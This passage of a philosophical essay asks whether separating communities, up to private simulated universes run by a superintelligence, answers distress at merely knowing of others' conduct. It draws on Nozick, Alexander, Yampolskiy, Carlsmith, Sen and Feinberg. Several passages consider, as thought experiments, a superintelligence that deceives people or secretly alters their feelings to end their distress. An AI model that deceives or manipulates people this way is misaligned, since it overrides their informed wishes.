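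Bader defends this result without calling anybody's preferences immoral. Given enough communities, everyone's preferences about their own community can be satisfied together, however much people differ. But preferences about other people's communities conflict as soon as those people want something else. A utopia for everyone can therefore be guaranteed to satisfy only people's preferences about their own community. It can't even give everyone the framework they want, because people want different ones.

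This is a better argument than simply declaring nosy preferences bad, but it achieves a utopia for everyone by not counting some of what people want. The townswoman might live in a village she would not exchange for any other, and by Nozick's measure she would be in utopia. But she would still believe that something terrible was going on in the next valley, so not all her wishes would have been met.

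### The wizard's islands

Forty years later, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described a similar scheme in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). He was trying to solve a problem with the harm principle. If the law counts only violence and theft as harms, it must allow a cigarette billboard that will lead some passers-by to get cancer. But if it also counts indirect harms, every faction can describe what it dislikes as harmful. The arguments then never end, with opponents of gay marriage predicting disease and opponents of religious schools predicting hate crimes.

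Alexander imagined a wizard who reveals an uninhabited archipelago and gives a free ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Conservatives start towns that allow only wholesome films, libertarians start towns with no business regulations, and people who want to lose weight start one where nobody may leave an open box of doughnuts in the doctors' lounge. Each colony has a charter, and only people who agree with it move in.

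A joint government, UniGov, has a few tasks. Its army stops colonies from invading each other and acts against those whose carbon emissions endanger the rest. UniGov also prevents what Alexander calls "memetic contamination" by barring colonies from broadcasting material to others that want to keep it out. Anyone who wants to leave, including a child, can ask for a free ticket at a UniGov embassy, and if a colony tries to stop them, UniGov burns down its city.

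UniGov would deal with unwanted contact, advertisement and material effects. It could do less about distress at bare knowledge, since founders who had left home to get away from the closed house would still know about it. Alexander expected feelings to soften, with atheist and Christian colonies seeing each other much as Democrats and Republicans do, as rivals within a larger whole that both are proud of. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because Democrats and Republicans spend much of their time trying to change the laws the other side lives under.

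Alexander himself doubted that the scheme was practical. There is no empty archipelago, and people rarely use the chances they already have to leave. Americans can move between fifty states with different taxes and gun laws, or try to settle in Canada, but few do so for political reasons, because they have homes, jobs, friends and relatives where they are.

Alexander was also annoyed by the hostility towards seasteading, a movement to build new settlements on the open sea. He saw seasteaders as people who wanted to go far away and bother nobody. He quoted a Reuters commentary that treated libertarians' plans for life offshore as a preview of what they hoped to build on land. But because the commentator was worried about what would happen on land, the example shows that a group may find it hard to convince others it will keep to itself, not that people object to distant strangers as such.

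### What a superintelligence would add

A superintelligence might be able to do the wizard's job. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark imagines a benevolent AI that rules the Earth and divides it into sectors, including ones for knowledge, art, pleasure, religion and traditional life. A few rules apply everywhere, such as bans on harming people and on building a rival superintelligence, and each sector can add its own. Only the AI may punish anyone, because a human who did so would be harming another human.

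Someone who breaks a local rule can usually choose between the local punishment and permanent banishment from the sector. In Tegmark's example, two women fall in love in a sector that punishes homosexuality with prison. They can go to jail or leave for good, losing any friends who stay behind. If they leave, their disapproving neighbours get a sector without such couples, and the women can live together elsewhere, where the AI won't let anybody pursue them.

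A superintelligence could offer more room, easier exit, stronger enforcement and tighter control of information than the older schemes. Bader points out that real communities, unlike Nozick's imaginary worlds, are hard to move between and interfere with one another. A superintelligence could reduce both problems.

States already own nearly all the land, so groups dissatisfied with every existing society have nowhere to start another. In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, Ramsahoye (2026) gives this as one reason the present world is far from Nozick's ideal. Machines that could build habitats in space or run simulated worlds would let even a small group have its own territory. Groups that far apart would also have fewer material effects on each other.

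Making it cheap to leave would help people who stay in a community only because they can't afford to move. Nozick recognised that it is fairer to tell a newcomer not to join than to tell someone who has spent her life in a community to leave when its rules change. He suggested that members could sign contracts requiring the community to compensate them if it changed, perhaps by enough to pay for the move. A superintelligence could make moving almost free and provide a house, a translator and an income at the destination. But it could not bring along relatives who didn't want to come, and for many people leaving them behind would be harder than the move itself.

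A human UniGov might fail to enforce the separation because it took bribes, lost a war or fell under the control of a faction that wanted to interfere. A capable enough AI could guard every border at once, and it would serve no faction if its makers had given it the right aims. Everyone's safety would then depend on those aims.

Only control of information is relevant to bare-knowledge distress. An AI could screen every message that reached a community, including those that human censors would miss. Ramsahoye adds the more disturbing possibility that states could use AI to design members who never wish to leave. Even without such design, a community could raise generations who had never heard of the closed house. They would also never hear of anything else outside that they might have had good reason to oppose.

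### A universe for each person

*Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy, 2019) proposes the most extreme form of separation, in which a superintelligence would give each person their own simulated universe.

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, was working on value alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what people want. He divided it into three sub-problems: finding out what each person values, combining those values in a way everyone can accept, and building a system that acts on the result. He assumed the first would be solved, perhaps by inferring values from behaviour or by scanning brains, and he set aside how to encode values in a machine.

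He thought combining values was the hardest of the three, and probably impossible without sacrificing some people's interests. A mathematical proof by the economist Kenneth Arrow, whom he cites, supports his pessimism. Arrow studied ways of turning individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. He proved that no method can always produce a consistent result while respecting unanimous preferences, comparing any two options only by how people rank those two, and preventing any one person from dictating the result.

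Yampolskiy's proposal avoids most of this problem, because a person's ranking would affect only that person's own universe. Some collective choices would remain, such as how much computing power each universe received and which rules applied to them all. Yampolskiy expected a superintelligence to handle these as a kind of operating system for the physical world, and he listed this among the unsolved problems.

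Each universe would keep adjusting to its owner's values. An owner could enter it as a software copy of their mind, or stay in their body while robots fed and washed them. The other inhabitants could be characters with no inner life. An owner could be a king, a slave or a villain, and could undo anything they later regretted. Two people could share a universe if they found a set of values that satisfied both. It would then fit each of them less well, so Yampolskiy wanted them to have the option of a "divorce".

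He also thought people should probably forget they were in a simulation, so that the feeling that nothing around them was real would not trouble them. Forgetting would also end bare-knowledge distress.

### The people the proposal leaves out

Yampolskiy claims that personal universes would be "strictly superior" to a single compromise for all possible agents "not valuing decreasing quality of value alignment for other agents", meaning everyone except people who want others to get less of what they want. He needs this exception because imitation people would not satisfy some malicious desires, such as those of a sadist who insists on real victims or a man who enjoys his wealth only when a real neighbour is poor.

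It is less clear whether the exception covers moral objectors. Suppose the members of the closed house moved to a universe of their own and, after years of reflection, lost all desire to eat their dead. Their universe would change with them and suit them as well as before. The townswoman would be delighted because she only wants the practice to stop, but someone who hated the members would not, because he wanted them to be frustrated. If the practice stopped while they still valued it, she might regret their frustration as a side effect.

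| Person | What they want | Content if the members freely gave up the custom? | Content with a private universe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recluse | Surroundings to her own taste | Doesn't mind either way | Yes |
| A distressed newspaper reader | Relief from the distress | Yes | Yes, if he can forget what he read |
| A spiteful neighbour | The members' frustration | No | No |
| The townswoman | An end to eating the dead | Yes | No, unless someone deceives her |

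If the exception applies only to people who want others to be frustrated for its own sake, it doesn't apply to the townswoman. But then Yampolskiy's claim is false, because she might prefer an imperfect shared world that banned the practice to a perfect private one while the practice continued elsewhere.

The exception could instead apply to anyone whose wishes, if granted, would leave somebody else with less of what they want. The claim would then hold, but the exception would cover a great many people. Besides the townswoman, it would cover everyone who wants to stop people from torturing real victims for fun, because a torturer would get less of what they want in a universe without real victims. The claim would mean little more than that private universes are best for people who don't mind what happens in anyone else's.

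A superintelligence could deceive the townswoman by giving her a universe where nobody had ever eaten the dead. Yampolskiy suggests measuring the quality of a universe partly by its owner's feedback, and her feedback would be excellent. But she would presumably refuse if someone explained the plan in advance, just as she would refuse the drug that made her forget the closed house.

Yampolskiy treats people who won't leave others alone as a security risk. He warns that agents with "extreme preferences" may try to sabotage other people's universes or the physical world that supports them. But most moral objectors would never sabotage anything. His proposal would protect the people they object to, which may well be right, but it doesn't address their objection.

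### Paperclips in the backyard

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) pictures the world as divided into regions that properly belong to different people, such as their bodies, homes and property. He calls a nosy preference, one that reaches into someone else's region, a "meddling preference", which is a more useful name for what Yampolskiy's exception is meant to cover. Wanting nobody to steal or commit assault is different, because it is a wish for the boundaries to hold.

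Clippy is a nickname for an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which kills everyone to get the materials. To separate the killing from the paperclips, Carlsmith imagines human neighbours who belong to a paperclip-loving sect that appeared in the 1960s. They are kind, cooperative and scrupulously law-abiding, and they spend their money on paperclips, which they stack in boxes in their backyards. Down the street, Alicia listens to noise music and Jim watches bad television while drunk. A liberal lets all of these people be, as long as they aren't breaking the law or hurting anyone.

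Carlsmith applies the label "meddling preference" to more people than bigots. A utilitarian who thinks that Jim would get more pleasure from Mozart has one. So does anyone who judges the whole world by how much happiness or beauty it contains, because the whole world includes every backyard. Since these preferences can come from benevolence as easily as from spite, an exception for malice isn't enough.

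Carlsmith does not think that privacy excuses everything, either. In his view, nobody may torture a child in private, or a digital mind on a home computer. He observes that people often justify crossing a boundary by pointing to a worse violation inside it. The closed house seems to contain no such violation, since its members consented while alive. The townswoman could answer that a corpse has boundaries too. Carlsmith admits that liberalism is not neutral on such questions and has to take a stand on where the boundaries lie.

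He excludes most differences as grounds for force, partly for a practical reason. The more differences people treat as justifying force, the more they must accept either constant coercion or a world in which everyone has the same values.

Carlsmith then considers a harder version of his example, in which the paperclip lovers work hard, trade honestly and grow richer than everyone else combined. The others all keep large, secure backyards, but most of the resources in the reachable universe become paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, though he compares it to a race to settle empty territory rather than an invasion. He defends tolerance and would compete for the galaxies by fair means. But even with separate backyards, he would still care a great deal about the paperclips, although they would harm nobody and most would be in distant galaxies.

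In a story by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, humans meet aliens who eat their own conscious children. A commenter called tailcalled, writing beneath Carlsmith's essay, says the two species could live apart in peace only if both had "non-totalizing preferences", so that humans, for instance, objected to the abuse of human children but not of alien ones. Few people who oppose child abuse could limit their concern this way, and it is hard to see why they should. It is more reasonable to ask the townswoman to limit hers, because the people in the closed house chose what happens to them.

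Another commenter, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, lists reasons why some people doubt that boundaries could last. Good defences may be temporary, because advanced technology might make it easier to build tiny machines that cross boundaries than machines that stay within them or keep the others out. If so, the strong enforcement that separate worlds depend on might never exist.

### Patches that stay sewn together

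Some researchers agree that nobody can merge everyone's values but would still keep people in one shared world. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject what they call the axiom of rational convergence, the idea that rational people with enough time and information would end up agreeing on a single ethics. They think disagreement persists even when people have more education and more time to think, so they would plan for it to be permanent. The quilt image comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a large, many-coloured quilt.

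Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, and their recommendations are mainly about AI systems. They say an AI should know enough about its setting to behave suitably there, and should keep learning from people's approval and disapproval. Communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use, and authority over those systems should be spread across many overlapping bodies, from individual users to regulators.

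Leibo and colleagues picture society as a quilt of communities, and they expect friction where those communities meet. For example, a religious baker refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, environmental campaigners lobby for rules that bind people with other priorities, and Indigenous communities try to make outside developers negotiate under traditional land law. Leibo and colleagues think groups can legitimately assert their norms in ways that affect outsiders. Their main concern is that courts, legislatures and habits of compromise settle the resulting disputes without violence.

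On this view the townswoman's complaint is ordinary politics. She may campaign against the closed house, and if she loses, she may go along with the result because she accepts the procedure or because she fears the police. This describes how existing societies hold together more realistically than the archipelago does, but it protects the closed house less, since a compromise could go against it, as happened to Mill's Parsees.

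Leibo and colleagues have a stronger argument against relying on a single enforcer. They think the main danger from advanced AI is that one entity, or one tight coalition, gathers overwhelming power. A superintelligence that guarded every border in an archipelago would have that kind of power, even if it used its power only to keep people apart. Several enforcers could check one another, although some of them might then side with people who wanted to interfere.

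Ramsahoye looks for a middle course between joining communities together and sealing them off from each other. The article classifies possible futures by how well cultures keep their identity and how easily people and ideas move between them. If cultures are weak and borders open, one expansionist culture may absorb all the others. If borders close completely, nobody can leave their community. Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote the part on this "symmetry problem", points out that the defences that keep a community safe also imprison its members. Filters that keep out a hostile culture also suppress dissent and block arguments that members might have learned from. Whether a community could filter selectively enough to avoid this is an open question.

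Ramsahoye is also more worried than Nozick about people who want everyone to live as they do. Nozick would have let imperialists run their own communities as long as they left others alone. Ramsahoye thinks this would work only if defences against cultural invasion were reliably stronger than the means of attack. Otherwise the system would have to exclude expansionist cultures, or even eliminate them. Under such a policy, a missionary community that had never threatened anybody might count as expansionist because it believed everyone should bury their dead and broadcast its reasons to anyone willing to listen.

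## The argument that the distress is a cost wherever the conduct happens

Separate worlds would spare the townswoman the sight of the closed house, but unless somebody deceived her, she would still know about it and might still lose sleep. Liberals reply that her sleepless nights give her no claim against the members. But for utilitarians, who judge acts and laws by how much happiness and suffering they produce, a sleepless night is bad whatever causes it, so they have to count hers against the meal, wherever the meal takes place.

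Such distress can be severe, as in Wolff's example of the devout Calvinist with a Catholic neighbour. Ten sympathises with Mill but argues that no consistent utilitarian can ignore the Calvinist's pain, because utilitarians must weigh every effect of an act. He cites a case from the philosopher John Rawls, in which most of a society abhors certain religious or sexual practices so intensely that the mere thought of them happening in private arouses anger and hatred. A utilitarian who wants to protect these practices must show that liberty does more good than harm in the long run, and Rawls warned that the attempt might fail.

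A utilitarian could define a harmful act as one that causes more pain than pleasure. The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* applies this definition to private homosexual acts between adults. Such acts may distress other people, but they are not harmful as long as they always produce more pleasure than pain. The utilitarian still has to weigh the pain against the pleasure to know whether the acts are harmful. Mill thought this weighing was unnecessary because such acts did others no harm at all.

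Utilitarians also disagree about what to add up. Classical utilitarians count pleasant and unpleasant experiences, whereas preference utilitarians count satisfied and frustrated desires, even when the person never learns the outcome. In Ten's example, someone who wants to be cremated gets what he wanted if he is cremated, although he will never know. A meal that no outsider ever hears about does outsiders no harm on the classical view, but on the preference view it frustrates the townswoman's desire even if she dies believing that the custom ended years ago.

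Anyone who counts every feeling must count the ugly ones too. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism, thought every pleasure good in itself, including pleasure at an enemy's pain. Mill's contemporary James Fitzjames Stephen drew on this view to defend punishing gross vice, partly because punishment gratified a hatred of the offender that he considered healthy. A legislator who followed Stephen would count the town's satisfaction at seeing the members in prison as well as its relief that the meals had stopped. Ten reads Stephen as supporting punishment only for gross vices that an overwhelming majority condemned, but cannibalism would probably be one of them.

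### Putting a price on disapproval

Some legal scholars also treat the distress as a cost. In 1972 Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed considered people who are unhappy because they know that someone else has sold himself into slavery or sold a kidney. They called such costs "moralisms" and classed them with the costs that a deal can impose on third parties, as when a landowner sells to a factory that pollutes the neighbourhood.

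A court can estimate the harm pollution does to a factory's neighbours and make the factory pay for it. Calabresi and Melamed thought that no court could put an acceptable price on a moralism, their term for distress at what other people do. They thought private bargains would fail too, because too many people are affected and each would hope that others would pay. The state must therefore either ignore this cost or, if it seems great enough, forbid the transaction that causes it. They noted that people may read what they like, however unhappy it makes their neighbours, and suggested that this might reflect a judgment that too few people share the unhappiness to justify a ban. That reasoning would not protect cannibalism, which would distress far more people.

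The economist David Friedman, in *Response to Bork and Landsburg*, accepts that this distress is a real cost but explains why the law might still ignore it. He imagines a man who picks the lock of an empty house, lives there for a few months and leaves it as he found it. The owner learns of the stay from a hidden camera, and only the knowledge upsets him. Friedman thinks the law should forbid the intrusion, because someone who wants to stay in the house can ask the owner's permission and offer rent. But nobody could draw up a contract between everyone who wants to read pornography and everyone who is upset that others read it, and a court couldn't check how upset they were. The law has to let one side decide and ignore the costs to the other, and it is much cheaper to leave the readers alone than to police them.

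Ten discusses a related argument from the philosopher Rolf Sartorius, that a utilitarian can support an absolute rule against interference if most interference does more harm than good and officials can't reliably identify the exceptions. Like Friedman's argument, this depends on the limits of human officials. A superintelligence that could measure distress and negotiate with billions of people at once might be able to identify the exceptions. Anyone who had defended the closed house only because nobody could do the calculation would then have to accept its result.

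### A sum with ten billion entries

Suppose that happiness can be measured in units and compared between people. In this invented example, a million people practise a custom and gain 5 units each, while ten billion outsiders lose 0.001 units each from knowing about it. The practitioners gain 5 million units altogether and the outsiders lose 10 million. Now suppose that the practitioners move far away, that this cuts each outsider's loss to a tenth, and that the number of outsiders then grows a thousandfold.

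| Situation | Practitioners' total gain | Number of outsiders | Loss per outsider | Outsiders' total loss | Which is larger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby | 5 million | 10 billion | 0.001 | 10 million | The loss |
| Far away | 5 million | 10 billion | 0.0001 | 1 million | The gain |
| Far away, with more outsiders | 5 million | 10 trillion | 0.0001 | 1 billion | The loss |

If *n* practitioners gain *g* each and *N* outsiders lose *d* each, the distress outweighs the gain when *N* × *d* is greater than *n* × *g*. A ban would also reduce happiness, for example through policing, fear and the distress of people who hate bans. If these losses total *C*, a ban that ended all the outsiders' distress would increase total happiness only if *N* × *d* were greater than *n* × *g* + *C*.

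Distance therefore helps the practitioners only if it reduces each outsider's distress faster than the number of outsiders grows. In the example, moving away would no longer be enough if there were more than 50 billion outsiders. With ten trillion, each person's loss would have to fall to a two-thousandth of its original size for the two sides to balance. Psychologists would have to measure whether distance reduces distress at all. But the technology that made separate worlds possible would probably also allow for many more outsiders who disapprove of them.

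Dividing humanity into small communities can make the result worse. Suppose ten billion people live in 10,000 communities of a million, and each community has a custom that its members enjoy and everyone else dislikes. With the original figures, each person gains 5 units from their own custom but loses about 10 from knowing about the other 9,999. If bans themselves did no harm, everyone would be happier if all the customs disappeared. Hart objected that giving distressed people a veto would leave no liberty worth having. Adding up the gains and losses here has much the same result, even though nobody has a veto.

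Real people probably wouldn't suffer this way, since few could keep 9,999 customs in mind, let alone resent them all. But the example also raises a doubt about adding up small losses. A loss of 0.001 units might be a moment's unease over a headline, and in the original case no outsider suffers more than that. If no number of such moments could justify taking away something central to a million lives, the legislator can't simply compare totals, and utilitarianism in its usual form is mistaken.

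### Prude, Lewd and the book

Counting preferences instead of feelings causes a different problem, which the economist Amartya Sen set out in a mathematical proof in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). Sen started with a very modest idea of liberty. Some matters, such as whether a person sleeps on his back or his belly, are his own business, and his preference should settle them even if a majority disagrees. He combined this with the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should prefer it too.

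His example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Either of them may read it, or neither. Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) gives their rankings of these outcomes.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

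In *Lewd and Prude*, the philosopher John Holbo (2009) quotes G. A. Cohen's account of the two characters' motives. Lewd enjoys such books but would enjoy corrupting Prude even more. Prude would like nobody to read the book, but thinks it less dangerous in his own hands than in Lewd's.

If the choice is between Lewd reading the book and nobody reading it, the decision is Lewd's, and he would rather read it. If the choice is between Prude reading it and nobody reading it, the decision is Prude's, and he would rather not. But they both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so by the Pareto principle society should prefer that too.

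As Econlib explains, these judgments form a circle. It is better for nobody to read the book than for Prude to read it, better for Prude to read it than for Lewd to, and better for Lewd to read it than for nobody to. Whichever outcome a planner chose, one of the two principles would favour a different outcome. Sen proved that no method of social choice can rule out such circles if it accepts whatever preferences people have, follows the Pareto principle, and lets at least two people each decide at least one matter.

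Prude and Lewd don't need to meet for the example to work. They could live in sealed worlds around different stars, with a superintelligence deciding which of them received the only copy of the book. Their rankings depend on who reads it, not where, so both the rankings and the circle would stay the same. Yampolskiy hoped to avoid the problem of combining people's values by giving everyone a private universe, but Prude also has preferences about what happens in Lewd's.

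The conflict isn't resolved if people describe the same event differently. The members might call their meal a funeral, for example, and the townswoman might call it a desecration. Mapping Ignorance reports a proof by the philosopher Hun Chung that individual rights can still conflict with the Pareto principle when a theory allows for such differences of perspective.

Holbo doesn't think the example threatens liberalism. If Prude agrees to read the book so that Lewd won't, they have both used their freedom, and liberals never promised to prevent foolish agreements. A commenter called dsquared objected that somebody would have to enforce the agreement. If Lewd picked up the book a week later, the state would have to penalise him for reading, and a liberal state shouldn't enforce every contract. The problem would be worse between sealed worlds, because an enforcer would have to watch what Lewd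 read for the rest of his life.

Another solution is for governments to ignore all "external" preferences, meaning preferences about what other people should do or have. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose argument Ten examines, proposed this and argued that otherwise some people would lose out because others thought less of them. For instance, a black patient might not get scarce medicine because white racists wanted a white patient to have it.

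Ten objects that this also excludes generous preferences. Parents who would prefer a theatre might want the town to build a swimming pool because their children love to swim, and it seems unfair to ignore that wish. He also points out that Dworkin's reason is about fairness and respect, and doesn't follow from utilitarianism. Someone who wanted to count the parents' wishes but not Prude's would need a reason for treating them differently, and it can't be that Prude's wishes are about other people, since the parents' are too.

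### Curing the distress instead

If only distress counts, the sealed worlds could solve Prude's problem. Someone could tell him that the book had been burned, and he would feel better whatever Lewd was reading. In the numerical example, a ban on the custom would end 10 million units of distress, but the practitioners would lose 5 million. Keeping the outsiders ignorant would end the same distress with almost no loss, so a classical utilitarian should prefer it.

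Sometimes honest reassurance would be enough. Wollheim's example is someone who wants marijuana banned because he believes it causes impotence. Good medical evidence might reassure him. Outsiders who imagine that people are murdered in the closed house might be less upset to learn that the members die naturally and have all consented. But false reassurance would work just as well on those who believed it, and a classical utilitarian could object to the lie only because of its effects.

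A superintelligence might also be able to change people's feelings directly. The townswoman would presumably refuse this, just as she would refuse the drug that made her forget the house. Her refusal matters to a preference utilitarian because she wants the meals to stop, and the treatment wouldn't stop them. It matters to a classical utilitarian only if the treatment, or the fear of it, would make people unhappy, and a secret treatment might avoid that.

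The members have reason to be wary of this solution, because the treatment could be used on them instead. A superintelligence could make them lose interest in their rite and enjoy something else just as much. If treatment took the same resources for each person, treating ten billion outsiders would take ten thousand times as much as treating a million practitioners. A planner who counted only feelings would have no reason to prefer treating the outsiders, even though that would leave the practitioners' way of life alone.

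Calabresi and Melamed mention someone whom no such remedy could help. He doesn't suffer himself, but he opposes a rule because he believes it makes God suffer. He has no loss to be compensated for, and a planner who counted only distress would give his objection no weight. The same would be true of someone who calmly objected to the closed house on moral grounds.

### Distress that rests on a moral belief

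Wollheim proposed in 1973 that utilitarians should calculate "as if in a world prior to the adoption of moral attitudes" (quoted by Ten), so that strong belief alone would not make an act wrong. In that world nobody has condemned the meal, so nobody is distressed by the thought that it is wrong, and most of the outsiders' losses disappear.

Ten answers that most of the distressed people are not utilitarians. They may condemn the meal on religious grounds that have nothing to do with its consequences. Their distress exists before a utilitarian begins to calculate, so he has to treat it as a fact like any other. Only a utilitarian would be irrational to feel this distress, since he would know that the meal did no harm apart from people's disapproval of it.

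Ten argues that even if Wollheim is right that disapproval can't make the meal wrong, disapproval can still help to justify a ban. A ban is a separate act with its own consequences, which might include relief for ten billion people. This distinction removes the absurdity that worried Wollheim, that the members would become wicked just because outsiders hated what they did. But the members could still be punished for something that even the legislator considers innocent. Many people would see that as a reason to reject utilitarianism, and Ten concludes that Mill's defence of liberty must rest partly on something other than utilitarianism.

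Wollheim also argued that people who condemn an act without pointing to any bad consequences are expressing a personal preference, and that such a preference can only be about how they themselves want to live. On this view, someone who thinks other men's homosexual acts are making him miserable is mistaken about the cause, which might be his own desires and fears. This may be true of some people, but Ten shows that it doesn't follow from the definition of a preference. People often have preferences about what others do, and Mill gave the example of disliking someone else's tobacco smoking.

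Wollheim wanted to exclude only distress that depends on a moral belief, so he still counted immediate disgust. Ten also noticed that, oddly, this would count the disgust of a newspaper reader who felt sick at the thought of the meal and couldn't say why, but not the disgust of one who had thought carefully about what the living owe to the dead.

### Whether a ban would breed more distress

Waldron would count some of the distress as a benefit, because it can shake people out of moral complacency. Simpson accepts that it may do this but sees no reason to think that the benefits always exceed the costs. His own objection to regulating offence is that regulation may produce more of the distress it is meant to prevent.

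Simpson distinguishes "raw" offence, an immediate and unreflective aversion, from "processed" offence, which lasts longer and depends on how people interpret what happened. In his example, a woman unexpectedly sees a man's genitals in public. Her first reaction will be much the same whatever the reason, but she is much more likely to brood on it if he exposed himself to her deliberately than if his clothes slipped on a sports field.

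Laws can affect how people interpret such reactions. Simpson draws a comparison with anti-smoking rules, which helped make a habit once seen as attractive or neutral seem seedy. He argues that when a state bans something because it is offensive, it tells people that their feelings of offence deserve special concern, which makes them more likely to dwell on those feelings. This can happen even if they aren't exaggerating or looking for reasons to be upset. He doesn't expect laws against noise or foul smells to have this effect, because people's dislike of such things depends much less on culture.

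If Simpson is right, the effect should be especially strong for bare-knowledge offence. Outsiders have not seen or smelt anything, so their distress depends almost entirely on what they think the conduct means. In the numerical example, banning the custom while the practitioners lived nearby would increase total happiness by 5 million units, before counting the costs of enforcement. But if the ban also made each outsider lose another 0.0001 units over each of ten other customs, it would create 10 million units of new distress and do more harm than good.

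Simpson admits that his argument depends partly on facts that nobody has established, and a ban might prevent more offence than it caused. He also recognises that people don't usually mind when a law makes victims feel justified grievances more strongly. Laws against sexual harassment may have had this effect, and few would call it a drawback. The townswoman could say the same about a law against eating the dead. Simpson answers that a liberal state shouldn't take sides on whether offence is appropriate when citizens deeply disagree about the conduct, but she may not accept that restriction.

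The same effect could weaken the case for separation. If a superintelligence sent the closed house to another star because outsiders were upset, the outsiders might conclude that being upset was a good reason to send people away, and start to mind the next unusual household more than they otherwise would. This would be less likely if the members had asked to leave.

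## The argument that the objection is moral and has no location

The townswoman would refuse any cure for her distress that let the meals go on. To a legal moralist her refusal makes sense, because her distress is only a sign of her belief that eating the dead is wrong. If the newspaper admitted that it had invented the story, she would be relieved that nobody had eaten the dead.

Moving the meal to another star changes nothing that she objects to. Most people already think this way about time. Roman crowds watched prisoners die for entertainment, and hardly anyone thinks this is less wrong because it happened two thousand years ago, though few people are troubled by it. The moralist asks why distance should make an act less wrong if time doesn't.

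The comparison supports her argument less than it seems to, because the prisoners were victims and liberals condemn their deaths too. Some acts are also wrong only in certain places. In a chapter included in Burra's course reader, the philosopher John Kleinig distinguishes acts that are evil in themselves, such as murder and fraud, from acts that are wrong only because a rule forbids them. Driving on the left, for example, endangers people in the United States but is compulsory in Britain, and Americans don't object to the British doing it.

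Treatment of the dead may be partly a matter of local custom as well. The Greek historian Herodotus tells how King Darius of Persia asked some Greeks at his court how much money they would want to eat their dead fathers. They said no sum would be enough. He then asked the Callatiae, an Indian people who did eat their parents' bodies, what they would take to burn them, and they begged him not to say such things. Both peoples apparently believed that children should honour their dead parents, but disagreed about how.

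If the townswoman believes only that people should honour the dead, the members of the closed house may be doing what she thinks is right, though in a way that horrifies her. Her objection applies everywhere only if she thinks that eating a human body dishonours it, whatever the eaters and the dead person meant by it. Many people probably think this.

### Evils that float free

Feinberg examined this kind of objection in *Harmless Wrongdoing* (1988), the last volume of his work on the criminal law. He used the word "evil" broadly, for anything seriously regrettable, and asked whether each evil gave somebody a grievance. A robbery gives its victim one. A contract that ruins a man who freely signed it may be an evil, but he can't complain that anyone wronged him. Feinberg called evils that have no connection with anyone's interests "free-floating". His examples included broken taboos, wicked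 thoughts and the pointless crushing of a beetle in the wild.

The dead consented to the meal in the closed house and the diners enjoy it, so if the meal is an evil, it is a free-floating one, meaning one that doesn't depend on anyone's interests. Such an evil doesn't depend on how far away anyone lives either. Strict legal moralism holds that preventing free-floating evils can be a good enough reason for a criminal law.

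Feinberg rejected strict moralism but conceded that some free-floating evils might be real. A liberal can therefore agree with the townswoman that the meal makes the world worse, and still deny that the state may punish anyone for it. Unlike a judge sentencing a robber, a judge who sent a member of the closed house to prison could not name a victim. Feinberg thought that an evil without a victim was too weak a reason to override a person's authority over her own life.

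This concession is more awkward when the conduct is worse. Feinberg discussed an example from the American writer Irving Kristol, in which consenting gladiators fight to the death in Yankee Stadium before willing adults. Many liberals would want to stop the fights. They could argue that people who learn to enjoy killing become dangerous to everyone else, which would bring the fights under the harm principle.

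Separation removes that argument, because if the gladiators and their audience moved to another star and never came back, they would endanger nobody outside. A liberal who still wanted to stop them could question whether the gladiators had really consented, or follow Hart, who was readier than Mill to let the law protect people from themselves. Otherwise he would have to admit that he objected to a free-floating evil. The closed house is a cleaner test than the stadium because its members suffer no injury that the law could protect them from.

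### Bold and cautious liberals

Feinberg distinguished bold liberals from cautious ones. Bold liberals hold that only harm and offence to others ever count in favour of a criminal law, so a free-floating evil, however real, counts for nothing. Cautious liberals give such evils a little weight but expect liberty to outweigh them in practically every case.

One reason for caution comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A doctor warns a woman that a child conceived this month will have a serious disability, but one conceived next month will be healthy. She doesn't wait. Her child has a life worth living and would never have existed if she had waited, so it is hard to say that she harmed him. Many people still think she did something wrong. The evil concerns someone's welfare, so it isn't free-floating, but it gives nobody a grievance, and a bold liberal has to give it no weight.

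The difference between the two positions could matter a great deal to distant communities. On the bold view, outsiders have no reason to use force against the closed house, wherever it is. On the cautious view, they have a weak reason, but it is usually outweighed by the harm that acting on it would do. Today that harm includes searches, blackmail and prison, and between stars it would include war. But a superintelligence might be able to stop the meals without violence or much loss of privacy. Cautious liberals would then have to rely on the value of liberty alone, and be confident that it outweighs the evil.

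Robert George, a legal philosopher who defends laws against vice, used Feinberg's concession against him in *Moralistic Liberalism and Legal Moralism* (1990). He argued in effect that if free-floating evils are real, preventing them is some reason for a law, even if stronger reasons outweigh it. Cautious liberals and moralists then disagree only about how much weight to give the evils. George also stressed that Feinberg's liberalism is itself a moral position, because it bases the protection of liberty on people's right to run their own lives. Feinberg therefore can't reject the moralist's laws simply because they enforce a moral view.

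George is right about cautious liberalism, but a bold liberal can resist him by holding that some real evils give the state no reason to act. A man who betrays an old friend's confidence does something bad, but most people would not say that the police have even a weak reason to arrest him.

Legal moralists disagree about this too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Moore thinks there is some reason to criminalise every moral wrong, including treachery between friends, and relies on liberty, privacy and the costs of enforcement to rule out absurd laws. Antony Duff thinks there is reason to criminalise only public wrongs. For Moore, the wrongness of an act would be just as much a reason to criminalise it if the act took place in a sealed world. Duff could say that such an act is not part of the public life of the townswoman's society, so that society has no reason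 to criminalise it.

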